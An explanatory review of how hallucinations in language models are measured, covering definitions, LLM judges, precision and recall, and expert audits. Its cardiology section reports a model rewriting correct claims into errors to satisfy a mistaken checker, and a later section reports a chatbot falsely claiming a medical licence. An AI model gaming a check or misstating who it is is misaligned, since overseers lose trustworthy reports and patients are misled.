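# Combining Expert Review with Automated Scoring to Evaluate Hallucinations in Language Models

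## What a combined evaluation measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source, such as an invented court case or a detail in a summary that is not in the original text. Developers and researchers measure how often hallucinations occur to compare models and to decide whether a model is fit for work such as answering medical questions.

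Checking by hand is slow. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students checked a model's answers to research questions against the papers that the answers cited. About 120 claims took around ten hours, and at that pace 10,000 claims would take more than 800 hours. Evaluators therefore leave most of the checking to an automated scorer, which is any program that gives a verdict without a person. A scorer that is a language model is called an LLM judge. Scorers make mistakes, so a combined evaluation also uses experts, meaning people with professional or research training in the subject of the claim, not crowd workers or general annotators.

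A combined evaluation runs in a fixed order, starting with a program that splits each response into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own. The scorer then marks each claim as a hallucination (a flagged claim) or lets it pass (an accepted claim). Evaluators send some cases to an expert, which is called escalation. Experts also conduct an audit by checking a sample of the scorer's verdicts, on both accepted and flagged claims, and recording their own verdict on each as an expert label. If two annotators disagree, or an annotator disagrees with the scorer, a further review called adjudication settles the disagreement. Finally, the evaluators combine the scorer's verdicts with the expert labels to estimate the error rate, which is the share of all claims in the dataset that are hallucinations.

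### Three tests that can disagree

Before an evaluation starts, someone has to decide what counts as an error. Evaluators use at least three tests, and a statement can fail one while passing the other two.

A model's answer can contradict a supplied source and still be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

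A model's answer can be consistent with its input and training data and still be false. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. No supplied document contradicts the answer and many older news reports support it, but by the end of 2024 it was false. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because they compare a model's output with its input and training data and treat truth as a separate question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for "plausible yet incorrect statements", which includes the Tokyo answer.

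A combined evaluation can also measure whether a claim lacks support from any source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film, a population of two million. The document supplied to the model mentions no population. Liu and colleagues mark the claim "unknown", so it is not a hallucination under their definition, which requires a false claim. An evaluator who requires a source for every claim would flag it.

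Some evaluators test support only against the source the model cites. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support it. One of its examples cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement was correct when the study appeared, but *Miranda* is about police questioning.

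The word "hallucination" has shifted between these meanings. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to any part of a summary that the article did not support, even if it was true. By that definition, 76.9% of the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles contained hallucinations, compared with 73% to 79% of the summaries from four systems of the time. The journalists' rate was high because their sentences introduced the articles and often included true background that the articles did not repeat.

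The strictness of a test can greatly change the reported hallucination rate. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at the company Augnito had an LLM judge score clinical notes that a language model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When the judge was told to flag anything not said outright, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it was told to accept reasonable clinical inference and given a medical knowledge base to consult, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The knowledge base may account for part of the drop, and similar averages do not prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. Still, most of what the strict judge flagged was very probably not an error that would matter to a patient.

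The definition of hallucination can even change which scorer looks best. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in bibliographies. The programs' ranking depended on whether a real paper cited with an error, such as the wrong conference, counts as a hallucination, and the paper reports that academic venues have not agreed on this. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what it takes as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict. That seems a minimal requirement, since a hallucination rate has no fixed meaning without this information.

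### Who has to check

The test also determines what a checker needs to know. Maynez and colleagues used trained annotators who were fluent in English. The annotators needed only the article to judge whether a summary was faithful, but they also had Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether it was true. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) make a similar distinction in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*: a program can check whether a claim contradicts a given text, while a claim that the text does not cover requires broader evidence or an expert's judgement.

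This holds only if readers need no training to understand the text. In one Augnito conversation, the patient takes Zestril and the note lists lisinopril, which is the same drug. The strict judge flagged the entry, and a lay annotator with only the transcript might well have flagged it too.

Support tests can also underrate experts, who often cite nothing. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) compares answers to medical questions from a board-certified physician and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then. The automated scorer, built partly on Llama 3.1 70B, gave the physician the worse hallucination score. His answers contained more factual claims and no references. When the researchers pressed him for a source, he said "med school". One physician is a small sample, but any scorer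 that rewards visible sourcing will penalize correct statements that specialists regard as too basic to reference.

### Context-sensitive errors

A context-sensitive error is an error in a statement that can't be judged without knowing the patient, jurisdiction, date, document or professional norm to which it applies. For example, "You need identification to vote" is true in only some American states. A treatment threshold may be correct under one edition of a guideline and out of date under the next. Masimov and colleagues found 37 flagged claims, out of 606, that followed a different edition from the one they were checking against. They also confirmed errors of population, in which the model applied a correct recommendation to a wider or narrower group of patients than the guideline specifies.

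Context also includes how professionals in a field use a term. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a system asked about "BVI noise" expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", but in the field concerned it stands for blade vortex interaction. The rest of the answer followed consistently from the mistake, and a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

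The definition concerns what knowledge a verdict requires, not who or what supplies it. An automated scorer given the right edition of the guideline may catch an outdated threshold that an expert could miss without knowing which edition applies.

### Precision, recall and the trouble with rare errors

For example, suppose a model's responses contain 10,000 claims, of which 300 are false. Falsehood is the only kind of error in this example, so the error rate is 3%. The scorer flags 210 of the false claims and wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 true ones.

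| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 485 | 695 |
| Accepted | 90 | 9,215 | 9,305 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are real errors, in this case 210 out of 695, or 30%. Recall is the share of real errors that the scorer flags, in this case 210 out of 300, or 70%. The remaining 90 errors are among the 9,305 accepted claims and make up about 1% of them.

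A real evaluation starts with only the right-hand column of this table, which shows that the scorer flagged 695 claims and accepted 9,305. Experts can establish precision by reading flagged claims. To establish recall, they must also read accepted claims, where they would find about one error in every 103.

This scorer correctly judges 94% of all claims, including 95% of true ones, yet about seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. True claims greatly outnumber false ones, so wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,700 true claims produces 485 flags, while catching 70% of the 300 false claims produces only 210. Anyone who counted every flag as an error would report an error rate of 6.95%, more than double the real rate of 3%.

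In general, if *e* is the error rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims that the scorer wrongly flags, then

precision = *r e* / (*r e* + *f* (1 − *e*)).

With *r* at 70% and *f* at 5%, precision is 86% in a dataset where 30% of claims are false, 61% where 10% are false, and 12% where 1% are false, even though the scorer is the same. If 300 of 10,000 claims are false, catching all 300 would raise precision only from 30% to 38%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 46%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with content moderation, likewise concludes that false positives dominate the error in machine-measured rates of rare events.

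When few references are hallucinated, even a scorer that catches most of them can produce mostly false alarms. Kim and colleagues queried GPT-5.1 in May 2026, without giving it a database to search, and it caught 84% of hallucinated references but wrongly flagged 41% of valid ones. If 2% of the references in a batch were hallucinated, 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, which they queried in September 2026, caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%, so about nine in ten of its flags would still be false at the same 2%. Later models may well improve on both rates, but a scorer with Opus 4.7's recall would have to flag fewer than 2% of valid references before most of its flags were right.

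Precision also depends on how hallucination is defined. In the cardiology study, the scorer was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Of its 606 flags, 284 were hallucinations under the study's definition, which requires that the claim contradict the guidelines, so its precision was 47%. Also counting the 37 claims from other guideline editions as errors would raise precision to 53%, with the scorer's verdicts unchanged.

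### Agreement beyond chance

Studies often report how well two sets of labels agree, whether the labels come from two experts or from an expert and a scorer. When errors are rare, raw agreement can be high even for a labeler that catches none of them. In the invented dataset, a program that accepted every claim would agree with the truth 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the scorer.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Its formula is

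κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here the scorer flags 6.95% of claims and 3% are false. By chance the two would coincide on an error in 0.0695 × 0.03 of cases and on a true claim in 0.9305 × 0.97, which together make 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.9425. Kappa is therefore (0.9425 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.40. The program that accepts everything gets 0.

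On a common scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat 906 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, and the two models agreed on 74.2% of them, for a kappa of 0.505. This kappa is higher than the invented scorer's, despite much lower raw agreement, because two thirds of the sample were flagged claims and chance alone would have produced agreement only about 48% of the time. Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely even for strong models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference verdict 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

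*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa measures agreement between two labellers, who may both be wrong, and that it can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the scorer handles the rare cases well. The invented scorer's kappa is 0.40 when 3% of claims are false, but would be 0.69 if 30% were false, with recall still at 70% and false alarms still at 5% of true claims. Kappas from datasets with different shares of false claims therefore cannot show which scorer is better.

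## How automated scorers reach a verdict, and what audits of them found

Most automated scorers for long answers check one claim at a time. Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with FActScore, in which a language model breaks a text into small factual statements and a program checks each one against evidence. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended it with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which searches Google for the evidence. According to Fan and colleagues, SAFE runs five searches for each claim. A language model writes each query based on the results so far, then decides whether the results support the claim.

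### From a response to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes, "On her podcast about electric vehicles, Jane Doe defended free markets while John Smith supported government regulation." Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use a very similar sentence in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* to show how a scorer can flag a true statement.

The scorer first splits the sentence into claims: Doe has a podcast about electric vehicles, Doe defended free markets, and Smith supported government regulation. A poor splitter can produce claims that are uncheckable or leave out information. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it might produce the claim that the flag is iconic, which nobody can check, and the claim that it has numerous stars and stripes, which drops both numbers. Some sentences also have two readings. A sentence saying that AI improved renewable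 energy and farming at Company A and Company B could mean that it improved both at each company or one at each. Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, discards such a sentence when the context doesn't show which reading is meant. Running on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, it discarded 3.2% of sentences for this reason.

Splitters differ greatly in how many claims they extract. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four of them, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore contributed 7,420 claims to their comparison, while SAFE's splitter contributed 22,786. Nearly all of SAFE's claims (96.6%) followed from the text, but SAFE extracted at least one claim from more than nine in ten of the sentences where human annotators had found nothing to check. VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences that contained a checkable fact, and later steps cannot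 catch errors in sentences the splitter skips.

Next the scorer restores missing context. The claim "John Smith supported government regulation" no longer mentions electric vehicles, so if a search finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI, the scorer will flag a claim that was true of the podcast. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model rewrite claims with as much context as possible, then ran both versions through a search and SAFE's verdict prompt. The verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. A language model gave both verdicts, so some of the changes may be due to the model's inconsistency. Missing context can also let a claim pass for the wrong reason. "Miller has been described as an architect" is true of a building architect called John Miller, but the original sentence was about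 Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies.

The third step is to find evidence. SAFE receives only the snippets that a search engine shows under each result, not the full pages. In one case from Fan and colleagues, a chatbot cited a review article for a claim about how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare decay. The review discusses this effect explicitly, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms.

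Even when an automated scorer has the right source, it must decide how closely a claim has to match it. Fan and colleagues' scorer accepted a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" had laid down a general rule about puns. A human annotator rejected the claim because no such rule appears in the ruling. In another case the scorer was too strict, rejecting a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the summary's sample classroom questions do not appear in the book. The annotators found the summary faithful.

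The score is usually the number of flagged claims divided by the number of claims checked. If the scorer wrongly flags the claim about Smith and accepts the two about Doe, the podcast sentence gets a hallucination rate of 33%, when the true rate is zero. The rate also depends on the splitter. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end, because "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also contains the claim that California exists. Three more claims of that kind would halve the podcast sentence's rate to 17%. Rates from evaluations with different splitters are therefore not comparable, even if everything else is the same.

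Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling at most five claims from each response. For computer code, their scorer reads the whole response instead of splitting it into claims, because programs often define their own functions, and a web search for one of these alone would find nothing and lead to a false flag. When a source for a legal claim will not open, they instruct the judge to record the claim as not hallucinated, which may hide some errors.

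### A judge that reads full sources

Fan and colleagues published their judge in February 2026 as part of HalluHard, a set of difficult questions on law, research, medicine and coding. The judge addresses SAFE's main weakness by opening the sources. For each claim, a planning model writes search queries for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if it finds enough evidence. In each round the judge typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF. It then picks out the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, checks whether the cited source exists as described (the reference check) and whether it supports the claim (the content check). The judge labels a claim a hallucination if it fails either check. If GPT-5-mini cannot reach a verdict, the claim goes to a model that can search the web itself.

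Fan and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with the two postgraduate students' labels for the same 120 or so claims. The last three rows of the table show the comparison with the students' consensus labels.

| Agreement between | Reference check | Content check |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge and annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
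| SAFE and annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge's 97.0% on references is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but that does not make it more reliable than a person, because consensus labels leave out many of the mistakes that only one annotator makes, such as failing to check a page number. On content, which is harder to check, the judge scored below the human figure.

The judge's lead over SAFE on content comes to only six or seven claims. In about half of the cases where the judge was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had not seen enough of the source. In the rest, the two scorers differed in how strictly they read the wording. The annotators disagreed mainly for the same reason, since one wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source and the other accepted a paraphrase. Reading the full source cannot settle such disagreements, though clearer instructions might.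 Fan and colleagues report only agreement, so their figures do not show whether the judge's mistakes were mostly missed errors or false alarms.

The splitting step did well in the same test. The judge's splitter extracted 128 claims, including seven that one or both annotators had overlooked. Only one of the 128 should not have been extracted.

In a separate check on legal cases, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The annotator could see each verdict before deciding, which may have raised the agreement. In one mistake, the judge rejected a correct citation to a 2003 appeals court decision because its searches had not confirmed the volume and page numbers.

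GPT-5-mini is more than a year old, and a stronger model would probably do better on the content check. But the stronger model would still need a rule for how much paraphrase to accept.

### A second model to sort the flags

Evaluators can also keep a scorer that flags too many answers and have another model remove the false positives. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this two-pass method to evaluate an offline Android medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren gave several models 2,989 questions, each with the correct guideline passages. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the passages or added an unsupported clinical claim. Incomplete answers and refusals did not count, since neither contains invented information.

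In the first pass Lynx-70B, a hallucination detector built on the 2024 model Llama 3, passed or failed each whole answer. It often failed answers that were merely incomplete. In the second pass GPT-5, released in August 2025, re-read every failed answer and sorted it by the type of fault. For Gemma 4 E4B, the small model inside the assistant, running on its original instructions, GPT-5 found:

- 51 contradictions
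- 28 unsupported additions
- 63 omissions
- 27 refusals

Only the first two types count as hallucinations. Excluding the others removed more than half of the flags and lowered the hallucination rate from 5.7% to 2.6%, leaving aside a few unclear cases. Ren puts Lynx's precision at 36% to 57%. The published counts for the nine combinations of model and instructions imply 47% to 93%, and the two ranges are hard to reconcile.

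Rechecking the flags can raise precision but cannot recover errors that the first pass accepted. Ren looked for such errors by having GPT-5 re-judge 50 accepted answers from each combination and extrapolating to the rest. The estimated hallucination rate for Gemma 4 rose from 2.6% to 19.1%. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, it rose from 1.0% to 96.0% under the most detailed instructions.

Ren sets these higher estimates aside as unreliable. Long answers often include sound medical detail that is missing from the three passages supplied, and GPT-5 counted that detail as unsupported. GPT-5 was also the harshest of five candidate judges in a separate test against physicians' ratings. Both points are fair, but a jump from 1% to 96% is far too large to be sampling error. Ren's definition of hallucination also includes any clinical claim that the passages do not support, so many of these answers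 do fail by that definition. The low rates count only what Lynx flagged and GPT-5 confirmed, so they are better read as minimums. They may still be useful for comparing models, although Lynx may miss more in long answers than in short ones.

### Similar leaderboard scores, different errors

Evaluators often choose a scorer from a leaderboard. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five scorers that judge whether a document fully supports a claim, a task known as AutoAIS (automatic "attribution to identified sources"). The leaderboard ranked them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a scorer flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small open model, ranked first with 77.4%, followed by the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with 76.2%.

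Despite these similar scores, the two scorers often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims flagged by at least one scorer, both flagged fewer than half on 5 of 14 datasets and fewer than 65% on 9. A developer diagnosing a model's errors from one scorer's flags could easily reach different conclusions from a developer using the other's.

Two scorers can have the same balanced accuracy but report very different error rates, because strength on supported claims can offset weakness on unsupported ones, or the reverse. On ExpertQA, a dataset of long answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had roughly the reverse pattern and the same balanced accuracy. Suppose each scored 1,000 claims, of which 200 were unsupported, for a true error rate of 20%. GPT-4 Turbo would flag 106 of the unsupported claims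 and 256 of the supported ones, and so report an error rate of 36%. Bespoke-MiniCheck would flag 136 and 376, for a rate of 51%.

In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the error rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct claims wrongly flagged, a scorer that counts every flag as an error reports a rate of

*r e* + *f* (1 − *e*).

This equals *e* only if the false alarms, *f* (1 − *e*), equal the missed errors, (1 − *r*) *e*. High balanced accuracy makes both smaller but does not make them equal. The difference between them also changes with the error rate, so a scorer whose estimate is about right for one model can be far off for another.

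Godbole and Jia found that automated scorers can underestimate or overestimate a system's error rate. On summaries of media interviews, all five scorers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 12.9 percentage points, while two of the smaller scorers overestimated the rates. These errors grew when a single bad claim made the whole summary count as wrong, with GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate reaching 29.8 points. The scorers were more reliable at ranking systems. In 26% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged whether the two systems differed significantly, but no scorer ranked a system above one that was significantly better according to the human labels.

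Some of the mistakes came from the scorers' heavy reliance on shared wording. In summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Other mistakes came from splitting long documents into pieces, as some scorers do, and checking the claim against each piece separately. A claim that draws on two distant passages can then look unsupported by every piece. When Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on split documents, on 8 of 11 datasets more than 10% of the claims whose wording was spread across pieces switched from supported to unsupported.

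A modest number of human labels can improve an automated scorer's estimates of error rates. In one experiment, Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck's cut-off until its estimated error rate for one system matched the human labels, then applied the same cut-off to five other systems. This reduced the average error in the estimates on all four groups of texts they tried, in one case from 14.4 points to 3.4. Correcting the estimates with a formula based on the scorer's measured hit and false-alarm rates made them worse on three of the four groups. The formula did especially badly when the labels came from the system with the fewest errors, because that system made too few errors to measure those rates well.

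These scorers date from 2024, and later models probably lean less on shared wording. The arithmetic applies to any scorer that makes mistakes.

A detector's overall score can reflect something other than hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activity instead of checking its claims. On RAGTruth, a dataset with three kinds of task, a leading detector called ReDeEP scored 0.73 for Llama 2 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that flagged only the responses to one kind of task, and flagged all of them, scored 0.71 because that task produced the most hallucinations. Detectors tuned on RAGTruth scored close to chance on another dataset. The tests used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now old.

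### The cardiology audit

The tests so far checked samples, but Masimov and colleagues' audit of November 2026 examined every flag that a scorer raised. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), 100 of them based on published patient cases. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, under instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, split the answers into claims, compared each general medical claim with five passages from the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. Only refuted claims counted as flags.

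The team tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times on every question, for 1,920 runs in total. This produced 606 flags, many for the same claim in different runs. The table shows how the auditors classified the flags and how many GPT-5.4 also refuted when it later judged the same claims from the same passages.

| Auditors' verdict | Flags | Also refuted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
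| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 | 234 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 113 |
| Deviation between sources: another source supports the claim and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 21 |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows another edition | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

Better retrieval raised precision only a little, from 44.7% when the program stored each guideline table as one block to 50.6% when it split the tables into single recommendations and searched only the section that the question came from. An ordinary user might not know which section that is.

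The second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.505), almost entirely because they disagreed over flagged claims. GPT-5.4 did not refute 223 of the 606 flagged claims, but it refuted only 11 of the 300 accepted ones. If the evaluators had kept only the flags that both models supported, as in Ren's two-pass method, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but they would have discarded 50 true hallucinations.

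The audit is weakest on the 113 claims that both models refuted but the auditors called verifier errors. A clinician confirmed the hallucination labels but did not review all 606 flags. If the auditors were wrong about all 113, precision would be 66%. That is unlikely, and GPT-5.4's verdicts are not independent because it also wrote the original answers. Still, the true precision could be somewhat higher than the reported 47%.

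#### Accepted claims

To find out what the scorer had missed, the clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. They included all 11 that GPT-5.4 had disputed and 89 drawn at random from the other 289 in the sample. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were 2 of the 89. Because disputed claims were overrepresented, Masimov and colleagues weighted the two groups by their share of the 300:

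(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%.

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, which is wide because the estimate is based on five errors. All five were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and none was an invention.

At a miss rate of 3.2%, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the scorer accepted would be wrong, well above the 284 true hallucinations among the claims it flagged. The scorer's recall would then be about 39%, though it could be anywhere from 23% to 75% within the interval. This estimate is rough, partly because the clinician judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, while the auditors judged whether flagged claims contradicted the guideline.

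Masimov and colleagues measured recall against the scorer's own flags. After grouping repeated flags, they had 59 distinct hallucinations. With any one retrieval method, a single run caught 36% to 41% of these, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Because all 59 came from the scorer's flags, the four retrieval methods together necessarily caught them all, and errors the scorer never flagged do not lower its recall.

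The gain from repeated runs is hard to interpret because each run appears to have started from a newly written answer. A hallucination in one answer may be missing from the next, so some of the variation between runs comes from GPT-5.4's writing rather than GPT-4.1-mini's checking. Three runs will find more of the mistakes a model tends to make on a question, but it is less clear how much they would help in checking one fixed answer.

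#### Errors introduced by correction

The system also tried to repair its answers. GPT-5.4 rewrote each flagged claim, GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, and the cycle repeated up to three times. The system fixed 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations, while 8 remained in a weaker form that was easier to defend. Most of the others went unresolved or became wrong in a new way.

The scorer wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and GPT-5.4 turned 15 of them into errors when it rewrote the answers. It had been told to fix problems that did not exist, and changing a correct statement was one way to pass the scorer's check. Of the claims that the scorer still refuted in the final answers, 49 were real errors, 17 of which (35%) were introduced by correction, and another 27 were correct.

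Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced hallucinations roughly tenfold, from 284 to 32. But the 284 are claims, while the 32 are final answers with at least one real error (1.7% of the 1,920 answers). Counting claims in both cases, the drop is from 284 to 49, or slightly less than sixfold. These counts exclude errors that the scorer accepted.

#### One clinician

A single practising internist, also one of the paper's authors, approved the questions, confirmed the hallucination labels and reviewed the accepted claims. The review of accepted claims was blind, which is a strength. But experts do disagree on such judgements, and no second clinician repeated any of the work, so nobody knows how often another specialist would have reached a different verdict. The sample of accepted claims contained only five errors, so a different opinion on two of them would noticeably change the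 miss rate.

The clinician reviewed only the 62 distinct claims that the auditors had provisionally labelled as hallucinations, so she could not have corrected any real hallucinations they had mislabelled as verifier errors. She moved three of the 62 to another class. This scorer probably did raise many false alarms, since that finding would hold even if all 113 doubtful labels were wrong. The exact precision is less certain and applies only to GPT-4.1-mini reading cardiology guidelines.

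### Planted errors and natural ones

Audits like this are expensive, so many researchers test scorers on errors they planted themselves. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert false statements, such as a wrong number or a made-up comparison, into human-written peer reviews of computer science papers, then trained detectors to find those statements. A claim counted as hallucinated if the paper under review contradicted it or did not support it.

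The detectors did well on planted errors. A version of Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews from one conference and tested on altered reviews from another, had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. Lin and colleagues then ran the same detector on 1,161 real reviews from the second conference. Two experts had already checked these reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was 7%.

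Most of that fall occurs because real errors are rare. About half of the altered reviews contained an error, to judge from the published scores, compared with 1.7% of the real ones. If the detector had kept the recall and false-alarm rate it showed on planted errors, its precision on real reviews would have been about 10%. The rest comes from false alarms, which rose from about 13% to 22% of error-free reviews. Some occurred when a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticize it and the detector treated the exaggeration as the reviewer's own, a problem the planted errors did not capture. Precision was similarly low in an earlier inspection of real reviews, with 11 confirmed hallucinations in 200 consecutive flags.

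The real reviews also changed which scorer looked best. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model with no special training for the task, caught 17 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, or about three. Its precision was around 85%. Twenty errors are too few to show that the trained detector has higher recall, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be chance. An editor using the trained detector would have had to read 272 flagged reviews, compared with about 20 for Opus 4.7.

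## Errors that need an expert's knowledge of context

Recent models are good at finding errors they can check against a document they are given, as Claude Opus 4.7 was in Lin and colleagues' peer-review test. Context-sensitive errors are harder to find because the scorer often isn't given the fact or rule needed to identify them.

A scorer can miss such an error for three reasons. It may lack evidence, such as the patient's history or the text of a cited case, and better retrieval or a fuller input helps with this. It may lack a criterion for counting a certain kind of response as an error, and a written rubric helps with that. Competent readers may also disagree about whether the response is wrong, in which case neither more evidence nor a rubric helps.

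| Kind of error | Why a scorer tends to miss it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the situation required | No criterion | A rubric that lists the required content |
| Breach of a professional norm | No criterion | A rubric item that names the breach |
| Real source cited for something it does not say | No evidence, if the scorer never opens the source | The full source |
| True rule applied to the wrong patient, place or date | No evidence about the case | The facts of the case, where someone has recorded them |
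| Lost qualifier, overgeneralisation or reversed cause | Splitting or searching drops the evidence | The full source and the whole conversation |
| Case on which competent readers differ | No agreed answer | A separate category in the results |

### Omissions

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests talking to a trusted friend or family member. Nothing in the reply is false, but it gives no crisis line, does not mention emergency services or professional help, and does not ask whether the user is in immediate danger.

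A scorer that checks one claim at a time cannot detect an omission, because there is no claim to check. A clinician finds omissions by comparing the reply with what the situation requires. Because omissions are not hallucinations, evaluators need to count them separately.

A hallucination rate alone can make dangerous responses look safe. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, on 2,075 mental health questions. Three annotators labelled each response, and senior experts settled disagreements. Overall, 6.5% of responses contained a hallucination and 13.2% omitted something a user could reasonably expect, including safety advice that the user had not asked for. On the 163 questions about crisis and suicide, the hallucination rate was only 4.3%, but the omission rate was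 36.2%.

Newer judges do detect omissions, but they also flag many complete responses. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 (August 2025) caught 72% of omissions and o3 (April 2025) caught 86%. The published scores imply that GPT-5 also flagged about half of the complete responses, and o3 about three quarters. The instructions may partly explain these false positives, because the omissions to look for included missing "counterpoints or alternative perspectives", which almost any short reply lacks.

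A rubric written for the situation would be narrower. For a message about self-harm, it could list a crisis line, emergency services, a question about immediate danger and a referral to a professional. Each item is a yes-or-no question that a current model can very probably answer. Experts write the rubric once, and evaluators can apply it to every model's response. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, with 20,288 rubric items for 4,695 medical test cases and a panel of 60 physicians to validate them. The best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025, hallucinated in 29.1% of cases.

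Rubrics only cover what their authors foresaw, and whether an item applies also depends on context. For example, 988 is an American crisis line, so it doesn't help someone in France.

### Breaches of professional norms

A user asked a chatbot about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression, and the reply began with "As a licensed mental health professional". An LLM judge in Hussain and colleagues' study gave the reply a hallucination score of 2 out of 10 and called it mostly accurate.

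The opening claim to hold a medical licence is false, so it is a hallucination. The judge's instructions listed wrong facts, invented entities and false citations, but not false claims about who is speaking. A scorer that splits responses into medical claims might also discard the sentence as a pleasantry. To a clinician the error is serious, because patients take a licence to mean that someone with training is accountable for the advice.

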